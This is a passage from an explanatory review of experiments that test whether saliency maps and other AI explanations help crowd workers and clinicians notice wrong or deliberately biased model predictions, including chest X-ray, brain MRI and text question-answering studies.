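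In the study, participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with how well the Grad-CAM map coincided with the object. This counts against a simple version of confirmation bias, in which people are persuaded by any map that covers the object. However, when the researchers told people the true class of an ImageNet photograph, accuracy in the four-way task fell from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. The researchers suspect that knowing the class led people to prefer maps that covered the object, but with 50 people per study, such small differences could be chance.

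Participants valued the explanations even though these hardly helped them find mistakes. Before switching to a model without explanations, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

HIVE tested individual errors by ordinary networks rather than wrongly trained models. A properly trained network can use the right parts of a bird and still confuse two similar species, and a faithful map of that error would show nothing odd.

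### Highlights that match the reader's own

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) introduces the term "explanation confirmation bias" to describe how people judge an explanation by whether it matches what they expected. For example, a reader may approve of a map because it highlights the words she would have highlighted herself.

This experiment used text instead of images. A language model answered questions about short passages, and 136 participants decided whether each answer was correct. Everyone saw four correct and four wrong answers, without knowing how many were wrong. Depending on the group, the passage had highlights from integrated gradients, from a version of relevance propagation, or from people who had marked the words that explained the answer. Other groups saw written explanations, only the answer highlighted, or no explanation. Participants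 believed that all the answers and explanations came from an AI system.

Across all groups, people accepted 515 of 544 correct answers. They also accepted 261 of 544 wrong ones, although they could have checked each answer against the passage.

| Highlights | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 97 of 120 (81%) |
| None | 95 of 120 (79%) |
| Relevance propagation | 87 of 120 (73%) |
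| Made by people | 92 of 128 (72%) |
| Answer only | 86 of 120 (72%) |

The differences in this table aren't statistically significant, and Pafla and colleagues say the study was too small to detect small effects. Participants rated the highlights made by people 1.2 points more helpful on a five-point scale than those from integrated gradients, but they didn't judge more answers correctly with the human highlights. The researchers speculate that the less convincing highlights made people check the answers more carefully.

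Participants who trusted the system more tended to make more mistakes, with a correlation of −0.38 between trust and performance. Trust may have made people careless. But the researchers measured trust after the last question, so the correlation could also arise because participants who had found the wrong answers by then had good reason to trust the system less.

The evidence for explanation confirmation bias is indirect. Participants rated the highlights made by people above those from integrated gradients only when the answer was correct, which suggests that they had similar ideas about which words should be highlighted. Pafla and colleagues also noticed the bias in themselves when they examined the maps before the study. They thought well of maps that highlighted the words they would have chosen and were disappointed by the others. They advise designers to present saliency maps as a way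 of exploring the data and not to call them explanations.

If people do judge maps this way, a network that relies partly on the right evidence and partly on a shortcut is especially dangerous, because a reader who sees the expected highlights may not check what else is highlighted.

### When maps taught people a model's rule

The best evidence in favour of maps comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, which asked people to predict a model's behaviour instead of rating it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) reasoned that someone who understands a network's rule can predict its answer for a new image. They recruited 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk. In each of three sessions, participants first studied images with the network's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the network's answers for new images without maps.

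One of the networks had the familiar flaw of telling huskies from wolves by the background. Another classified leaves that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third task used ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified, and the maps were supposed to help people understand its errors. The researchers scored each method by comparing people who had studied its maps with people who had studied only the predictions:

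$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{share of the network's answers predicted after training with maps}}{\text{share predicted after training without maps}}$$

A utility of 1 means the maps made no difference. For the huskies and wolves, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted an average of 82.5% of the network's answers over the three sessions, compared with 61.6% for people without maps. This gives a utility of 1.34.

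| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The last row is a control group, which saw maps of whatever stands out visually in an image. These maps contain no information about the network, and they didn't help with the huskies and wolves. The improvement in the other groups therefore came from the maps' information about the network, not from having a colourful picture to look at. Each group had different people, so they can't have improved by seeing the same images twice. The earlier husky test on 27 students had neither safeguard.

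For the ImageNet errors, no method did better than having no map. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024), a doctoral thesis by one of the study's authors, concludes that maps are sufficient for identifying biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. The thesis suggests this may be because networks reason too differently from people, or because maps reveal too little, showing where a network looks but not what it perceives there. The second limitation matters less when a map highlights the snow behind a wolf, since anyone who sees the highlighted area can tell that it is snow.

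Colin and colleagues also found that common measures of faithfulness did not predict which maps would be useful to people. The visual complexity of the maps was a better predictor of where they would fail. A faithful map may therefore still be useless to a developer who can't make out the pattern in it.

The husky result shows that people can see a shortcut on a map and learn how it affects the predictions, but not that they would reject the model, because nobody asked them to decide that. Most of the 27 students withheld their trust, but they had also seen two mistakes that suggested the model was relying on snow. Adebayo and colleagues' testers had to judge a shortcut network on photographs where the shortcut led to the right answer. If the students' ten photographs had likewise shown only wolves in snow and huskies without it, the students would have had ten correct predictions to weigh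 against the odd maps.

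## Trials in which clinicians saw maps from a biased model

Clinicians should be better at reading saliency maps of medical images than crowd workers are at reading maps of faces. They know which parts of an X-ray matter for pneumonia, so they should notice when a map highlights something else. The US Food and Drug Administration partly relies on this. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report for the University of Michigan that the agency has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

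### Maps that highlighted bones and body fat

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the same university tested this expectation in a randomised trial, published in JAMA in December 2023. They used vignettes, short descriptions of real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

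Each clinician saw nine vignettes between April 2022 and January 2023. Two had no AI input, to measure how well the clinicians did alone, and six included a model's predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations and 231 to see only the predictions. The explanation was a heat map of the patient's chest X-ray.

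Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model, and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its maps highlighted low bone density, which is common at that age. Another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people. Its map highlighted body fat, as one of the researchers explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). The flaw was therefore visible in the maps, and the trial tested whether clinicians would act on it.

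| Diagnostic accuracy (change from no AI, in points) | Prediction only | Prediction and map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% (+2.9) | 77.4% (+4.4) |
| Biased model | 61.7% (−11.3) | 63.9% (−9.1) |

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The biased models lowered their accuracy by far more than the standard model raised it, and the maps hardly reduced the loss. The news service HealthDay (2023) reports that the maps improved accuracy with the biased models by 2.3 points, which differs slightly from the table because of rounding, and that this was not statistically significant. Even if the benefit was real, the maps recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy. Clinicians who recognised the warning in the maps and ignored the model should have returned to about 73%.

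The maps were also associated with a gain of 1.5 points for the standard model, which had no flaw to find. If they had worked as a warning, they should have helped much more with the biased models. Malcom and Smith give no confidence intervals, so differences of a point or two deserve little weight, but a drop of 11.3 points is hard to dismiss. The trial's public registration, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* (2023), dates from nine months after the survey ended, so it can't confirm which comparisons the researchers planned in advance.

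The maps did not work as a warning. To use them that way, a clinician had to recognise that the bright areas were bones, realise that bones aren't evidence of pneumonia, and then set the prediction aside. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Medical knowledge may even have hindered them. Old people get pneumonia more often, and obesity raises the risk of heart failure, so a doctor could find a plausible medical reason for highlights related to age or weight. The published accuracy figures don't show how many clinicians missed the problem and how many explained it away. A highlighted hospital tag on an X-ray might have been a clearer warning, because a tag has no plausible medical link to disease.

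### Neurosurgeons with an ordinary model

Maps also added little when the model had no deliberate bias. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive type of brain tumour, from lower-grade tumours on 25 MRI scans. The neurosurgeons judged each scan three times: alone, after seeing a neural network's prediction, and after also seeing a SmoothGrad map. The researchers chose SmoothGrad because it was the most faithful to this network of the 16 attribution methods they compared.

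The neurosurgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% unaided to 87.7% with the network's prediction, a statistically significant gain. Adding the map raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not significant (p = 0.35). The network alone was right on 88% of the scans. The neurosurgeons' averages give each person equal weight, including six who dropped out after 2 to 17 scans. Weighting every judgement equally gives 82.5% unaided, 86.2% with the prediction and 86.8% with the map.

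The overall figures don't show what happened when the network was wrong, but Jin and colleagues' counts of the 759 judgements can be used to separate those cases from the ones where it was right.

| | Right alone | Right after the prediction | Right after the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right (670 judgements) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Network wrong (89 judgements) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

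The neurosurgeons lost eight correct judgements when they saw a wrong prediction and regained one when they saw the maps. They changed only 13 judgements after seeing a map, nine for the better and four for the worse.

In interviews and comments, the doctors complained that the map showed a location without a reason. One couldn't work out why it highlighted one part of a tumour but not another that looked the same, and called it "just confusing". The doctors' agreement with a map also wasn't a reliable sign that the model had graded the tumour correctly. On average, they rated their agreement with the map at 3.1 out of 10 for one correctly graded tumour and 6.7 for one wrongly graded tumour, although the researchers raise a question about the second tumour's official grade.

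Before each map appeared, the researchers asked whether the neurosurgeon wanted to see it. About two thirds of the participants wanted maps for fewer than 30% of the scans, and they were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the network. This is a sensible way to save time, but a doctor who makes the same mistake as the model has no particular reason to open the map.

The order of the three judgements may have made the maps look less useful than they are. Each neurosurgeon had already answered twice before seeing a map and may have been reluctant to change the answer, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment also used an ordinary network that made occasional errors, so it provides little evidence about how neurosurgeons would react to a systematic flaw.

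### Convincing explanations for wrong advice

The type of explanation can affect how readily physicians accept advice. An experiment in 2022 had 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight chest X-rays and then see advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes on the X-ray marking the areas that supposedly supported the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison.

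When the advice was right, the physicians gave the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, those rates fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, which were not significantly different. The physicians also followed the advice faster with boxes, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that they checked it less. Yet they didn't rate the boxes as significantly more useful than the comparison images.

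Radiologists had made both kinds of explanation by hand to imitate a high-performing system. The physicians therefore saw an expert's explanation attached to bad advice, whereas those in Jabbour's trial saw an odd map that could have alerted them. There was no group without explanations, so the low scores don't show how much harm the explanations did, and some of these X-rays may have been hard to read anyway.

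*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) did include predictions without explanations. Six radiologists judged whether 36 lung nodules were malignant, with help from a model that was wrong about half of the selected cases. Some predictions came with scores for features such as the sharpness of the nodule's edge, and some with both scores and example images. Showing both improved the radiologists' accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as more explanation was provided. The study is weak evidence because it had only six participants and used different nodules in each condition, but its results agree with those of the larger experiment.

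### How rarely researchers test for harm

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. About two thirds of the studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect, and one (by Gallée and colleagues) had mixed results.

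Both successful trials used explanations other than ordinary maps. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases, and in the other, 10 saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations make clinicians compare alternatives instead of passively looking at a highlighted area. That is plausible, but the groups were small.

The two negative results date from 2025. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast-cancer model, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. Diagnostic accuracy was lower with the more detailed explanations. Bergomi and colleagues found that ten clinicians followed a model's predictions 86% of the time. The review describes this figure once as compliance across all explanation types and once as compliance even on deliberately misclassified cases, so it's unclear how many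 errors the clinicians accepted.

The review also describes two further experiments, which it excluded from its main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) collected 2,760 decisions about mammograms from 92 radiologists and found that heat maps didn't make the radiologists rely less on wrong suggestions. Nagendran and colleagues (2024) tracked physicians' eyes and found that the physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This may partly explain why visible warnings fail.

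The review's totals make explanations look somewhat better than they are. It counts 23 of 34 studies as showing that explanations improved decisions, and gives the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as an example. Most of that rise came before anyone had seen a map. The review acknowledges this in its detailed discussion of the study, but still counts the study as a success.

*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (Sümer, Huber and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of explanations from that of predictions. Clinicians tried to identify genetic conditions from face photographs. One group saw only a model's predictions, and another also saw saliency maps and scores for regions of the face. Participants found the support useful, especially when it agreed with their own reasoning, but it had limited impact on their diagnoses. People who like an explanation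 because it agrees with them are at risk of confirmation bias, which could keep them from noticing that a model is biased.

### From vignettes to hospital wards

A clinician reading a vignette can't examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague. Any of these might expose a wrong prediction, so a biased model could do less harm in a hospital than in the trial. Gallée and colleagues add that their radiologists saw a flat image of each nodule instead of the usual three-dimensional scan, which may have made them less confident and easier to sway. But trial participants have been asked to look at the explanation, whereas a busy doctor may skip it.

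Six AI predictions are too few for anyone to notice that a model always predicts pneumonia in very old patients. Over several months, a doctor might notice the pattern, or she might get used to the model and stop checking its predictions. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians long enough to learn which happens, and none that measured the effect on patients.

The harm in practice also depends on how many patients the bias affects. Suppose a hospital's model works like the standard model in Jabbour's trial for most patients and like a biased one for a share $p$ of them. If the trial's figures carried over exactly, and the clinicians saw no maps, the gains and losses would cancel out when

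$$2.9\,(1-p) = 11.3\,p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{2.9}{14.2} \approx 20\%$$

With maps, the same calculation gives 4.4 / 13.5, or about 33%. If a fifth of the patients were over 80, the hospital's average accuracy would therefore barely change after it introduced the model, even though diagnoses for the over-80s became much worse. Anyone checking for this would have to measure accuracy separately for each age group.

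The few studies in working hospitals have had mixed results. In a 2020 study by Carlile and colleagues, as described by Ud Din and colleagues, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and Grad-CAM maps for COVID-19 pneumonia during their normal work. The physicians didn't change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Doctors who ignore an accurate model might ignore a biased one too, and vignette studies would then exaggerate both the benefit of accurate models and the harm of biased ones. But Liu and colleagues (2025) found that a system with real-time explanations improved the grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres. Neither study tested a deliberately biased model.

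### Experience and training

Experienced clinicians may be less influenced by AI advice. In Jin and colleagues' study, AI assistance helped junior neurosurgeons more than senior ones. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among doctors who adjusted insulin doses with help from a model that listed its reasons. Junior doctors became significantly more accurate, while senior doctors hardly changed. Junior doctors may therefore also lose more accuracy when the advice is bad, but these comparisons don't test that.

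Training might help clinicians read the maps. Jin and colleagues propose tutorials on what a model can do and how to think about its explanations, but they didn't test any. The 220 physicians who read chest X-rays all got a tutorial and a practice case first, so their results can't show whether the tutorial made a difference. A simple warning is probably not enough. In the dog-classifier experiment, people who knew about possible shortcuts gave networks with SmoothGrad maps the same median ratings as people who didn't know.

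A useful trial would randomly assign clinicians to training or no training and then show both groups maps from sound and biased models. The sound models are needed because a course that only made clinicians suspicious of AI would also protect them from a biased model, but they would lose the 4.4 points they gained from a sound one.
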